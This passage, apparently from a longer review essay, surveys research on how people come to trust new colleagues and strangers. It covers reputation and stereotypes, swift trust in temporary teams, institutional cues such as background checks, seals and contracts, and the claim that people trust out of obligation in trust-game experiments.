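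| Reputation categorization | Other people speak well of the stranger, or of a group the stranger belongs to | A good name reflects competence | A former manager praises the newcomer |
| Stereotyping | The stranger's sex, occupation or other visible category | This person is like others of that kind | The newcomer is an accountant, and accountants are careful |

A truster can use all three at once, since the newcomer from the other office may also have a strong reference and a job that suggests discretion.

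Reputation differs from a track record because the truster has observed none of the conduct behind it and depends on what other people pass on. Ronald Burt and Marc Knez, who studied managers at a high-technology firm in the 1990s, argued that colleagues prefer to tell people what they seem to want to hear. A manager who already thinks well of someone therefore hears mostly good stories and grows more certain without being better informed. Second-hand trust can also be well founded. Brian Uzzi (1997) described New York clothing firms that began dealing with each other through a go-between both already knew, and that extended their trust in the go-between to the new partner.

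A simple label can change how people treat a stranger. Lewicki and colleagues describe an experiment in which Morton Deutsch (1960) led players to believe that their partner was cooperative, competitive or interested only in personal gain. Players cooperated significantly more with a supposedly cooperative partner than with a supposedly competitive one.

Watanuki and Moraes, in *First impressions matter*, tested all three processes on 233 students at a Brazilian university, many of whom already had jobs. The students imagined that someone at work had falsely accused them of wrongdoing, and that an outside auditor would work with them online for two months to contest the claims. They had up to ten minutes to look at the auditor's Facebook and LinkedIn profiles. Half saw discreet profiles that set out the auditor's credentials and kept family and politics private. The other half saw profiles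 in which the auditor argued with strangers, posted about meals and said little about qualifications.

Students who saw the discreet profiles thought the auditor more similar to themselves, more helpful, better qualified and more reliable, and each impression was associated with more trust. For trust in the auditor's competence and dependability, the standardized coefficients were 0.38 for credentials, 0.33 for reliability at work and 0.17 for similarity. Multiplying the coefficients along each route from profile to trust and adding the results gives about 0.21. This is close to the correlation between disposition and first-day trust among the trainee accountants and larger than the effect of disposition in the same experiment (0.11).

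The students had seen none of the auditor's work, but they rated the auditor's performance of duties at 3.5 out of 5, the highest average of any measure in the questionnaire. Those ratings can only have been guesses or politeness. The evidence for the separate routes is weaker than the evidence that the profiles mattered. Watanuki and Moraes assigned the profiles at random, but the students reported their impressions and their trust in the same questionnaire, so someone who liked the auditor could have given high marks throughout. The profiles also showed some conduct, such as picking fights online, so they gave the students more than a category to judge by.

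### Small tests and the illusion of control

The 1998 model's second cognitive process, the illusion of control, comes from research on chance. In a study by the psychologist Ellen Langer (1975), people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted more than four times as much money to sell it as people who had been given one, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

With a new colleague, the illusion works through a small test. The consultant asks the newcomer to send a harmless document by noon, it arrives at 11:30, and the consultant feels safe sending the confidential files. But the test shows very little, because most unreliable people would also pass it when nothing tempts them to do otherwise. If 80% of newcomers are reliable, and 98% of reliable people and 90% of unreliable people would send the document on time, then about 81% of those who pass are reliable. The consultant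 therefore has reason to be only one percentage point more confident than before. A more revealing test would have to tempt an unreliable person to misbehave, which would put the consultant at risk.

The 1998 article extends the illusion of control from lottery tickets to colleagues without testing it. The nearest evidence comes from *How to create trust quickly*, for which Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2020) surveyed 172 project managers. They thought people might build trust quickly by drawing out signs of trustworthiness from new teammates, but found that doing so made little difference. This counts against deliberate testing as a major source of early trust. It is weaker evidence against the illusion of control, since people under an illusion may not know what made them confident.

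### Swift trust in temporary teams

Film crews, surgical teams and cockpit crews often consist of people who have never worked together and must start before they can get to know each other. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, argued that members of such groups decide whether to trust each other based on categories, above all roles. For example, a camera operator trusts the sound recordist because the production company would not have hired someone who could not record sound. Thompson (2014), in *Swift trust*, quotes their definition, in which team members presume that "the necessary experience and learning were gained elsewhere".

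Meyerson and her co-authors proposed several conditions under which this kind of trust develops more readily:

- People deal with each other in their roles. Trust grows faster than when they deal with each other as personalities, and it suffers when someone behaves inconsistently or when roles blur.
- The team comes from a small labour pool. People who depend on a narrow circle for their next job are more vulnerable to a bad reputation.
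- Members depend on each other moderately. People who hardly need each other have little reason to trust, while people who need each other for everything may have too much to lose.

The labour-pool condition can be reconciled with one feature Thompson lists for temporary teams, that members do not expect to work together again, if the team as a whole will never meet again but some members, or their friends, probably will. Part of swift trust is then a judgement about incentives, of the kind Williamson and Coleman had in mind, such as the expectation that the sound recordist will do a good job because word gets around.

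Members also help to create the trust they presume. They act as if everyone were trustworthy, others see this and do the same, and people who feel trusted often try to deserve it. Some members hedge, for example by keeping a backup recording in case the sound recordist makes a mistake. A hedge lets people start work sooner but reduces how much they depend on each other, so an observer who saw only the smooth cooperation would overestimate their trust.

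Role-based trust may even be stronger when people know less about the person in the role. Kramer mentions a plane crash in which the cockpit recording captured the two pilots telling each other that they had little experience and doubted they could cope with the ice. Passengers who knew only that two qualified pilots were flying the plane would have trusted them more than the pilots trusted themselves.

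The survey by Kroeger and colleagues compared seven possible bases of swift trust and found that those related to team composition mattered most. Information about reputations and institutional affiliations had much weaker effects, which fits poorly with the 1998 model, where both are important. One possible explanation is that professional project managers assume their teammates have acceptable reputations and affiliations, because everyone on their teams has passed some check. In an experiment that gave participants descriptions of teammates, Robert and colleagues found that categories and disposition to trust had the most influence when swift trust first formed.

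The best-known field evidence comes from *Is Anybody Out There?* (Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner, 1998), which studied 75 teams of four to six people who lived in different countries, never met, and worked together for eight weeks through electronic messages. In the early phase, trust in the team depended most on how honest members thought the others were, and least on whether they thought the others cared about them. This is roughly what one would expect if trust rests on roles, since a role implies standards of conduct but not affection.

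However, the project began with two weeks of trust-building exercises, which changed how members saw one another. Their trust therefore did not rest only on assumptions they had brought with them, and some of it may have come from the first messages. Jarvenpaa and Leidner closely studied some of the teams and concluded that swift trust can arise in them but is fragile.

### Kramer's bases of presumptive trust

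Roles and categories belong to a longer list that Kramer drew up of substitutes for knowing someone personally. Kramer calls the result presumptive trust, meaning an expectation that people have about the average member of their organization. It covers everyone inside the organization and nobody outside it. Its main bases are these:

- **Categories.** People credit members of their own group with honesty and goodwill, as in unit grouping.
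- **Roles.** People trust the system that selects, trains and supervises those who hold a job. As the psychologist Robyn Dawes put it, we trust engineers because we trust engineering.
- **Third parties.** People transfer trust from someone they know to someone that person vouches for.
- **Rules.** People expect colleagues to follow rules that everyone has learned to take for granted.

Hewlett-Packard let its engineers take laboratory equipment home for their own use. The political scientist Gary Miller argued that this policy showed employees that managers trusted them, and led everyone to expect cooperation in return. A new engineer who saw an unlocked storeroom on the first day would have had reason to trust colleagues they had not yet met.

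A group can also insist that new members act with trust before they feel any. The sociologists Gary Alan Fine and Lori Holyfield (1996) studied the Minnesota Mycological Society, a club of wild mushroom gatherers. A member who misidentifies a mushroom can make others seriously ill, yet at club banquets experienced members press novices to eat what others have cooked. Novices may be anxious, but they eat in front of everyone. This looks like high initial trust, although some of it is social pressure. The custom is safe because the club carefully trains its members to identify mushrooms. If members were careless, the same custom would give novices a false sense of safety.

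### What a shared group adds

Psychologists have tested unit grouping by creating groups that mean almost nothing. Henri Tajfel and colleagues (1971) told schoolboys that their groups were based on which of two painters they preferred, but assigned the groups at random. The boys then divided money between other boys whom they could not identify. They gave more to members of their own group, although they gained nothing by it.

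Trusting one's own group is different from favouring it. In *Group-Based Trust in Strangers*, Margaret Foddy, Michael Platow and Toshio Yamagishi (2009) had students choose between two strangers, one from their own group and one from another. Each stranger had money to share, and the student would receive whatever the chosen stranger decided to give. Students strongly preferred the stranger from their own group, even when they generally thought better of the other group. The preference weakened when students learned that the stranger would not know the student's group.

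This result changes the inference the 1998 model attributes to trusters. The students expected members of their own group to treat them better, not simply to be better people. That expectation makes sense only if the other person knows that they share a group. A newcomer from the consultant's own firm therefore seems safer partly because the newcomer knows that the consultant is a colleague.

*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled experiments and found that people cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations. Someone playing with a member of their own group would cooperate more than someone playing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if groups made no difference. The effect was 0.19 standard deviations when players' results did not depend on each other's choices and 0.42 when they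 did. It was also weaker when players moved one after the other, as they do in the trust game. Most of these experiments measured cooperation rather than trust.

These modest differences do not explain why strangers in the trust game send half of their money. Balliet and his co-authors found that people favoured insiders but treated outsiders no worse than strangers whose group they did not know. This suggests that players' trust in anonymous partners does not come mainly from imagining them as members of their own group. At work, where colleagues know that they belong to the same organization, shared membership can raise initial trust, but from a level already well above zero.

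### When the category counts against the stranger

The same processes can make people trust a stranger less. In *Discrimination in a Segmented Society*, Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy (2001) had Israeli students play the trust game with partners whose surnames suggested either European (Ashkenazi) or Eastern Jewish origins. Students sent men with Eastern names roughly half as much as they sent men with Ashkenazi names, because they wrongly expected the men with Eastern names to be less trustworthy. Simple dislike does not explain the gap, since students playing the dictator game, where no money comes back, did not discriminate in this way.

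Real categories often have a bad reputation, which can count against a stranger. Balliet and his co-authors found that people do not treat outsiders worse than unidentified strangers, but the experiments they pooled included many groups with no history, about which people have no stereotypes. Thompson's list of the errors to which category-based judgements are prone includes too much trust in people who have done nothing to deserve it, but also negative stereotypes and gossip. Kramer's first-year students showed a mild version of the problem when they were quick to take slights from second-year students personally.

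Mistaken distrust can also spread from one person to the next. In two experiments, with 135 students and 226 online participants, people played ten trust games in a row with different partners. They used what one partner had done to decide how far to trust another member of the same group. Three other experiments on trust suggest that people tend to judge insiders as individuals and outsiders by their category. One careless contractor could therefore harm the next contractor's prospects, whereas a careless colleague would mostly harm their own.

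### Trusting someone because they are different

A person's different profession can be a reason to trust them. Members of a surgical team differ in training and loyalties, but a surgeon relies on the anaesthetist precisely because the anaesthetist can do something the surgeon cannot. The Brazilian experiment fits this view. When students judged an auditor's competence and dependability, the auditor's credentials counted more than twice as much as their own similarity to the auditor. For emotional trust, which concerned whether they could share problems with the auditor, similarity counted more than the auditor's helpfulness to others.

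A role is good evidence of what someone can do, but weaker evidence of whose interests that person will serve. Johansen (2007), in *Trust in Initial Encounters*, gives the example of employees whose managers bring in an outside consultant to reorganize the company. Professional norms encourage the consultant to do good work for the managers, which may include cutting the employees' jobs. The employees could be quite sure that the consultant is competent and still have no reason to trust the consultant enough to admit that their department has little work.

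Johansen argues that role-based trust is typical of encounters with little at stake. When the stakes are high and interests conflict, he or she argues, people look beyond the role for signs of how this particular person will treat them. The argument is theoretical, but it gives a reason to expect swift trust to be strongest in teams like film crews, whose members may disagree about many things but all want the film finished.

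### Which categories are good evidence

A category can give people a sensible starting estimate of how likely a stranger is to behave well, but only if its members differ from other people. Selective entry is one way to ensure this. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who want to enter a profession are reliable. An entrance exam that admits 90% of the reliable applicants and 30% of the unreliable ones lets in 63 reliable people and 9 unreliable ones, so 87.5% of the profession's members are reliable. If the exam admits 90% of both groups, or if anyone may use the professional title, the share stays at 70%, and people learn nothing about reliability from the title.

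Selection on one quality need not help with another. An accountancy exam may keep out people who are bad with numbers but let in people who gossip about clients, and the consultant worried about confidential files cares mainly about the gossips. Training and supervision after entry, and the risk of losing a licence, can also make members more reliable.

Swift trust depends on this kind of filtering having already happened. New teammates who trust each other at once are then relying on evidence that other people gathered. Membership in an arbitrary group is no such evidence of character, although members may still be right to expect favourable treatment from each other.

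Even a selective category loses value if outsiders can imitate its members. Johansen cites Diego Gambetta and Heather Hamill (2005), who call this mimicry and argue that people copy the visible properties of trustworthy individuals to gain the advantages of being trusted. In the example, 21 of the 30 unreliable applicants failed the exam. If 12 of them claim the title anyway, 63 reliable and 21 unreliable people use it, and the share of reliable people falls from 87.5% to 75%. A consultant can still rely on the higher figure after looking up the newcomer's name in the profession's register, but not after only reading the title on a business card.

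## Institutional cues: trusting the setting

When the consultant looks up a newcomer in a professional register, the reassurance comes from the organization that keeps the register and strikes people off it. This is institution-based trust, which the 1998 model divides into situational normality (things look as they should) and structural assurance (rules or guarantees offer protection). McKnight and his co-authors illustrate normality with a customer who walks into a clean, uncluttered bank finished in wood and marble, takes this as a sign of care and prosperity, and becomes more willing to hand money to an unfamiliar employee. Deposit insurance is a structural assurance. Either can exist without the other, since a shabby branch may have full deposit insurance and a fraudulent business may look reputable without offering any protection.

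The idea of situational normality goes back to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who argued in 1963 that people depend on things being typical and proper, and that surprises confuse them. The idea of structural assurance comes from the sociologists Lynne Zucker and Susan Shapiro (not the Debra Shapiro who proposed the three bases of trust). Zucker (1986) studied the United States between 1840 and 1920, when migration, long-distance trade and the rapid turnover of firms made it harder to rely on people one had dealt with before. She argued that institutions can produce trust where personal experience cannot.

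Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, argued that people manage to depend on strangers they cannot choose, watch or punish, such as emergency room staff, by relying on "guardians of trust", including licensing bodies, auditors and insurers. Someone hiring privately might pick a person they know, agree on terms and spread the risk. Guardians do this on a large scale by screening and policing applicants, writing general rules and selling insurance. In an early example that Shapiro takes from Max Weber, Protestant congregations in America investigated candidates' morals before admitting them, and a certificate of membership then earned a newcomer credit from strangers in other towns.

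### A contractor's first day

Suppose the consultant's firm hires a contractor for three months. The contractor has passed a background check, has signed a confidentiality agreement and wears a badge. All three make the situation feel safe, but they do different things.

Suppose also that 10 of every 100 contractors would mishandle a confidential file, and that each mishandled file costs the firm $2,000. Giving a file to an unchecked contractor then costs $200 on average. If the check leads the firm to reject four of the ten, perhaps because they have a record of similar trouble, six of the remaining 96 would mishandle the file, or 6.25%, and the average cost falls to $125. If the agreement also lets the firm recover half of any loss, the average cost falls to $62.50, whereas the badge changes neither the risk nor the cost.

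The check therefore gives the consultant a reason to think better of the contractor. Signing the agreement shows very little about the contractor, since almost anyone who wanted the job would sign. But the agreement can change what the contractor does, because someone who would have sold a file for $1,000 may not if the penalty is $5,000.

A photo badge lets the consultant tell that the person at the desk is the person the firm checked, provided the firm gives these badges only to people who have passed the check. The consultant learns nothing from a badge that reception gives to every visitor. The table adds two more of the safeguards that Shapiro describes.

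| Cue | Does it help predict how the contractor will behave? | Does it limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Yes, if it keeps unreliable people out | No |
| Signed agreement | Somewhat, by making misconduct costly | Partly, if the firm can recover its losses |
| Access to only the files the job requires | Only by removing opportunities | Yes |
| Insurance against misconduct | Not directly | Yes, by paying for the loss afterwards |
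| Badge, tidy reception, familiar forms | Only if a real check stands behind them | No, unless the badge also restricts access |

Insurance could even make matters worse, because someone with generous cover may become careless. But insurers often inspect their customers, set standards and audit records to avoid having to pay. Shapiro reports both views and does not settle the question.

### First visits to an online seller

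Online sellers are a good test of these ideas because a first-time visitor has little to go on except the setting. McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury asked 343 students at three American universities to imagine that their landlord would not fix a broken air conditioner and that a friend had mentioned a website called LegalAdvice.com. The students rated their trust in the site before seeing it, then visited it to look up their legal rights and rated it again. The researchers had built the site for the study. Most of the survey questions came from *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce*, an earlier paper by the same team that also used an invented legal advice site.

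The researchers told half of the groups of students that the site belonged to a law firm rated among the top 50 in the country. They told some groups that the site had a seal from TRUSTe, which certifies privacy policies, and others that it had one from the Association of Trial Lawyers of America. The seal then appeared on every screen, larger than the menu buttons. The table gives standardized coefficients for each influence on trust, so 0.25 means that a difference of one standard deviation in the influence goes with a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in trust.

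| Influence | Beliefs, before visit | Beliefs, after visit | Willingness to depend, before visit | Willingness to depend, after visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Structural assurance of the web | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Praise for the law firm | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Privacy seal | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Trial lawyers' seal | 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
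| Quality of the site | – | 0.68 | – | 0.40 |

None of the figures for the seals differs reliably from zero, although 83% of the students who had a seal on their screens remembered seeing it. When the researchers asked what the privacy seal suggested, many students did not know, and others suspected the seller was only trying to look safe. Attorneys' reputation may have weakened the lawyers' seal. The students' confidence in attorneys averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale, while their beliefs about the unknown website averaged 4.8.

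Other seals may work better. McKnight and colleagues cite one study in which people who noticed the WebTrust seal had higher expectations of a site and were more willing to buy, and another in which WebTrust did better than a rival seal. A seal can help only if visitors know what its owner checks and respect the owner.

Structural assurance, measured here as how safe the students thought the web was in general, did predict trust. But the study did not manipulate that opinion, so something else about the students could explain both the opinion and the trust. The seals were the only assurances assigned at random, and they had no effect. Praise for the law firm was also assigned at random and had a small effect.

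The large figures for site quality call for the same caution as the Brazilian experiment with the auditor's profiles, because the students rated both the site and their trust in it on the same questionnaire. When a well-made site answers a legal question, the visitor has also seen the seller do part of the job, so the site is more than a cue.

The setting may still matter to customers who have bought before. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, studied experienced shoppers who returned to the same seller. Trust was higher among shoppers who believed the site had safety mechanisms, those who found its interface typical (a form of situational normality), and those who thought the seller had nothing to gain by cheating. These customers already had a track record to judge by, so the results don't show what creates trust on a first visit.

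### The look of an office

Few studies have tested situational normality at work. In *Trusting the “Look and Feel”*, Baer, van der Werff and colleagues followed 165 new accountants at a large firm in Ireland through their ten weeks of training. About three weeks in, the accountants rated how normal and how attractive their workplace seemed, and how well the firm had kept its promises. Later they rated the firm's trustworthiness and their willingness to trust it.

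Accountants who found the setting more normal thought the firm somewhat more competent (a coefficient of 0.17) and more honest (0.14), but no more caring (−0.01). The combined effect of normality on trust through these beliefs was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. An attractive setting had a larger effect, 0.17, mostly by making the firm seem more caring and honest. Perhaps an ordinary office is enough to avoid doubts about competence, while a pleasant one suggests that someone made an effort for the staff.

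In a second study, 1,039 people recruited online imagined they had worked at such a firm for three weeks. Baer and colleagues randomly varied the description of the office and whether the firm had kept its promises. A normal office again made the firm seem more able, and possibly more honest, but no more caring. An attractive office improved all three ratings.

Whether the firm had kept its promises mattered far more than its office did. On a five-point scale, people rated the firm's concern for its employees at 3.53 if it had kept its promises and 1.95 if it had broken them. Judging from the reported test statistics, promises explain about 37% of the variation in perceived ability that the other factors don't explain, compared with about 6% for an attractive office and 2% for a normal one. Both studies concern trust in an employer, but the 1998 model depends on newcomers extending that trust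 to their coworkers, which they may or may not do.

### Trust in the person or in the system

The sociologist Mark Granovetter objected in 1985 that arrangements such as contracts "do not produce trust but instead are a functional substitute for it". On this view, a consultant who hands over the files because the contractor has signed an agreement trusts the courts, not the contractor. McKnight and Chervany reason the same way about a supervisor who depends on a video camera. Gefen and colleagues also leave reliance on technology out of their definition of trust, because technology can be capable and reliable but can't have integrity or goodwill.

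Shapiro replied that a safeguard replaces trust only if it removes practically all uncertainty about the other person's conduct, which most safeguards do not do. Personal ties also work partly through sanctions, since a friend who cheats may lose the friendship. A definition of trust that excludes cases backed by sanctions would therefore exclude much of the trust between friends.

Bachmann and Inkpen (2007), in *Trust and Institutions*, add that people still place this trust in the other person or firm, and that the institution is only their reason for it. The consultant needs to expect that this contractor, knowing about the law, will keep quiet, but does not need an opinion of contract law in general. McKnight and colleagues likewise describe institution-based trust as a perception that the context ensures the people in it are trustworthy.

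If the safeguards stopped working overnight, the contractor would still have passed the background check, so the consultant would still have reason to expect better conduct than from an unchecked stranger. Here the reply succeeds, because the institution has supplied evidence about the person. If the agreement became void, however, the contractor would lose a reason to behave well, so the consultant would have less reason to expect good conduct.

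Whether confidence in the agreement counts as trust in the contractor depends on the definition of trust. If trust means accepting vulnerability because one expects the other party to act well, it counts, since fear of a lawsuit is one reason people act well. It does not count under the stricter definition that Robert and colleagues use, which requires being willing to accept vulnerability whether or not one can monitor or control the other party. Relying on insurance is not trust under either definition, because insurance makes the firm less vulnerable without improving its opinion of the contractor.

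A questionnaire that asks only how willing people are to depend on a new colleague can't separate these cases. The experiment with the legal advice site also asked students what they believed about the seller. Those who thought the web safer also thought better of the seller, which suggests that safeguards do more than make people willing to depend on someone. But the coefficient on students' opinion of the web was smaller for those beliefs (0.13) than for their willingness to depend on the seller (0.20).

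### When safeguards support trust and when they replace it

Bachmann and Inkpen expect safeguards to matter most when two parties have had little contact. For example, if two managers whose firms have just formed a joint venture both know that the contract offers legal recourse, they can concentrate on the work and worry less about protecting themselves. The contract should matter less as they learn more about each other. Bachmann and Inkpen did not test this proposal. McKnight and colleagues had similarly expected structural assurance to matter less with familiarity, but found no significant drop in its effect once students had seen the website. However, the whole session lasted only about 35 minutes, which is very little time to get to know another party.

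A contract helps in this way only if courts are willing to enforce it and the partners rarely mention it. A manager who keeps threatening to sue may get compliance but will probably lose the other side's cooperation. Bachmann and Inkpen also think that institutions are stronger in some countries than in others, so new business partners can rely on them more in Germany than in China or India. If so, findings about initial trust in one country may not apply in another.

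Safeguards can also let people find out whether strangers deserve trust. Kuwabara argues in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (2015) that people without outside enforcement protect themselves by returning to partners they know, and so learn little about anyone else. In this account, trust in strangers grows through gradual exposure to them at moderate risk. In one of Kuwabara's experiments, people who recalled their eBay feedback scores became more trusting and trustworthy.

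Safeguards need to be moderate because strict ones can replace trust and block the evidence on which it could grow. A contractor with access to only one client's files could still misuse them, so the consultant learns something when the contractor doesn't. But if the contractor may read the files only on a locked screen with a supervisor in the room, even a dishonest one will behave well, and the consultant learns little from it. The managers in Strickland's experiment had the same problem with the subordinate they had monitored closely.

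Safeguards can seldom replace trust completely. Shapiro points out that people often hire an expert because they lack the knowledge to write precise instructions or judge the results. A firm can write a contract that forbids a contractor to copy files, but the contract won't help it judge the contractor's analysis if nobody on the staff understands it.

### When the cues fail

Badges and seals can be faked as easily as professional titles, and a normal-looking office costs a fraudulent firm no more than an honest one. Baer and colleagues note that organizations have more direct control over their physical setting than over most other influences on trust, and could use it to manage impressions. A setting that employers can shape so easily is weak evidence of trustworthiness for newcomers. Background checks are harder to fake, but Shapiro mentions purchased degrees and fabricated licences,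 which would pass any check that looks only at the documents.

Cues also become less reliable over time. Suppose that each year one of the 90 reliable contractors who passed the check becomes unreliable, because of debts or a grievance. After four years, 10 of the 96 would mishandle a file, or 10.4%, which is slightly more than the 10% among unchecked contractors at the start. The badge and the note in the personnel file would still look the same. Colleagues have little reason to check again, because a normal setting lets people work without thinking about it.

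There is some experimental evidence that favourable cues still matter after people have had a reason to doubt them. In the second study by Baer and colleagues, the look of the office made little difference to how able people thought the firm was when it had kept its promises. When it had broken them, people thought it more able if the office looked normal or attractive. Baer and colleagues suggest that people rely more on mental shortcuts when they are trying to make sense of a broken promise. However, the study used an imagined job, the pattern appeared only for ability, and the broken promises did far more harm than a good office could repair.

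Guardians can also fail. Shapiro describes bond-rating firms that were paid by the companies they rated, and companies that adjusted their deals until they got the rating they needed. Investors who saw only the rating could not tell. Because guardians depend on one another, one failure can set off others. The usual response is to add another guardian, such as an auditor for the auditors. A consultant who doubts the contractor's background check can order a second one, but then has to trust whoever carries it out.

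## Obligation: trusting without expecting it to pay

Dunning and colleagues argue that much of the trust between strangers comes from discomfort with refusing it. People feel that they ought to trust a stranger because refusing would question the stranger's character, and they act on that feeling even when they doubt that the stranger will behave well. For example, a consultant who orders a second background check on a contractor may have to explain it, and the contractor could take it as an accusation. Many people would send the contractor the files to avoid that conversation.

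Disposition, categories and institutional cues mostly lead people to trust by giving them reason to expect a good outcome. People who feel obliged to trust don't need such a reason. Obligation could therefore explain why, in the 2009 studies, about twice as many players handed over their money as their own estimates justified.

### The evidence for an obligation

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which players could keep $5 or hand it to a partner. For some players, the partner then chose whether to repay. For others, the partner had to flip a coin to decide, so the partner's character could not affect the outcome. When the partner chose, 67% of players handed over the money, but only 44% did when the coin decided. Players also thought it less rude to keep the money when the coin decided, and these ratings helped to explain the drop statistically.

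This design makes several other explanations unlikely. The partner stood to gain either way, so generous players should have handed over the money about equally often in both versions. People who dread betrayal should have preferred the coin, which can't betray anyone. Dunning and colleagues add that the coin slightly improved the odds of repayment, presumably compared with what players expected, because most partners in the 2009 studies did repay.

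Two further studies, with 121 and 97 students, compared two games that had the same payoffs but a different order of play. In the trust game, Ann and Ben each got $5 if Ann refused to trust Ben. If she trusted him, Ben could choose $10 for each of them, or $15 for himself and nothing for Ann. In the other game, Ann and Ben had the same options but chose at the same time. Each student made Ann's decision in both games, 10 to 15 minutes apart.

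| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted in the trust game | 63% | 56% |
| Cooperated in the simultaneous game | 31% | 36% |
| Average expected chance of a good partner, trust game | 44% | 49% |
| Average expected chance of a good partner, simultaneous game | 39% | 34% |

In the first study, expectations differed by only 5 percentage points between the games, but behaviour differed by 32. In the second study, expectations differed by 15 points and behaviour by 20, so expectations may explain more of the difference in behaviour there.

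Dunning and colleagues call the simultaneous game a prisoner's dilemma, but they concede in a footnote that it doesn't strictly qualify. In a true prisoner's dilemma, Ann would earn more by exploiting a cooperative Ben than by cooperating with him, but here she would earn less ($5 instead of $10). Her only financial reason not to cooperate is fear that Ben will take advantage of her. The comparison with the trust game is still fair, because Ann faces the same payoffs there.

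People consider refusing rude in one game and acceptable in the other, even though Ann expresses the same doubt about Ben in both. The researchers think this is because people see the games as different kinds of situation. Online respondents likened the simultaneous game to poker, chess and roulette, and the trust game to helping a colleague or doing someone a favour. When the researchers told the students afterwards that the two games were largely equivalent, many looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires.

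Players' feelings were consistent with trusting out of obligation. On average, they felt more tense and guilty about keeping the money than about handing it over, whereas with coin flips, lotteries and the simultaneous game, they felt worse about taking the risk. The difference in unease between keeping the money and handing it over explained 13% of the variation in trust. Expected repayment explained 9%, pleasant feelings about giving 6%, and tolerance for risk 0.3%. Among players who trusted, 41% said they did not want to or had mixed feelings, but only 18% said they should not or had mixed feelings about whether they should.

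Unease predicts the decision to trust only slightly better than expectation does, and most of the variation remains unexplained. We also can't tell from the ratings whether unease caused the decision, because someone who has already decided to trust may then say that refusing would feel bad. Dunning and colleagues treat the feelings as a sign of a norm, which they regard as the cause.

They also tested whether players trusted in order to look good. Players trusted just as often when their decision was completely private, and less often when it was hypothetical, even though a hypothetical choice lets people appear generous for free. But if not even the partner could find out, a refusal could not offend anyone. People would then have to have internalized the obligation, much as some people avoid speaking ill of others behind their backs.

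Generosity is harder to rule out. Players were no more willing to bet on a coin flip when a win would also pay a stranger $10, and the researchers cite two studies in which giving in the dictator game was unrelated to trust. But Kovacs and colleagues found a link between giving and trust in a much larger sample.

People who trust out of obligation may prefer to avoid the situation. Dunning and colleagues mention a field experiment in which people dressed as Santa Claus asked shoppers leaving a Boston department store to donate to charity. Asking raised donations by 70%, but 30% more shoppers left by a side door where there was no Santa.

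### The case against a duty to trust

Several psychologists doubt that people feel a duty to trust. Thielmann and Hilbig (2017), in *Should Versus Want*, called the claim bold and cited earlier findings that suggested otherwise. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic Trust*, argue that trusting others cannot be a general social norm. If it were, people who always followed it would be easy to exploit, and others would punish anyone who refused to trust.

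In *Trustworthiness is a social norm, but trusting is not*, Muldoon, Bicchieri and Xiao asked people, with rewards at stake, how others would react to the players in a trust game. Participants expected that most people would not punish a player who refused to trust, whether the partner was a stranger or a friend. Most participants did expect people to punish a partner who failed to repay.

This is good evidence against a norm that society enforces, but weaker evidence against a private sense of obligation. People follow many rules of politeness that nobody enforces, and the unease that players report could be enough to make them comply. The exploitation argument depends on how often people abuse trust. In the 2009 studies, someone who trusted every time would have made money. That could change if dishonest people could identify those who always trust.

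Dunning and colleagues suggest that a community can benefit from teaching children to trust, even if nobody remembers the reason for the rule. In one study, Austrian schoolchildren could give a bag of toys to another child, who then received four bags and could return two. About 70% of the ten-year-olds handed over their toys, compared with 27% of the kindergarteners. Fewer children gave up a bag simply so that another child could have four (27% of the older children and 17% of the younger). The pattern fits a norm that children learn, although older children may also be better at predicting that the other child will share.

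Krueger and his co-authors think that people who can't work out the odds fall back on heuristics, simple rules that use little information and often work well enough. They list ten, including social projection and doing what most other people do. One rule is to trust completely or not at all, because partners tend to return more than the first player's stake only if that player has invested everything. Another is to look mainly at one's own possible gains and losses and ignore how tempted the partner will be to cheat. People who care about their reputation also have a reason to trust, since observers think people who trust are more moral and no less competent, unless there were clear warning signs.

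Some behaviour fits such rules better than it fits an obligation. In the usual trust game, the first player starts with the money and has to move it to trust the partner. Evans and colleagues compared this with a version in which the partner started with the money and the first player had to take back whatever they did not want to invest. Undistracted players behaved much the same in both versions. Players distracted by another task moved less money in both, so they trusted less in the usual game and more in the reversed one. A habit of leaving things as they are explains this difference, but a duty to trust does not.

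Krueger and colleagues include social norms in their list, but concede that it is unclear whether norms lead people to trust too much once researchers account for the other rules and incentives. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the excess trust comes from a sense of duty.

### Why expectations predict trust so weakly

Both sides agree that players' expectations of a partner are often a poor guide to whether they trust. On the obligation account, a felt duty outweighs the expectation, while on the heuristic account, players may not be thinking about the odds when they decide. To test the heuristic account, Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, gave 244 Americans 24 trust decisions with varying payoffs. One group estimated the chance of repayment only after making all its decisions. A second group estimated it just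 before each decision. The third made no estimates but learned how many partners out of 100 had chosen to repay.

The more clearly players had the chance of repayment in mind, the more it affected whether they trusted. Each extra percentage point in the expected chance of repayment raised the odds of trusting by 0.8% in the first group, 6.3% in the second and 13.5% in the third. For example, someone who trusts half the time when they expect a 40% chance of repayment would, at 60%, trust about 54% of the time in the first group, 77% in the second and 93% in the third.

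This supports the heuristic account of why expectations seem unimportant, but it does not explain why people trust so much. Players trusted in 54% or 55% of their decisions in all three groups. If they trusted too much because they forgot about the odds, reminding them should have made them more cautious. The average decision needed a 49% chance of repayment to break even, but players who made their own estimates expected about 40% to 44%.

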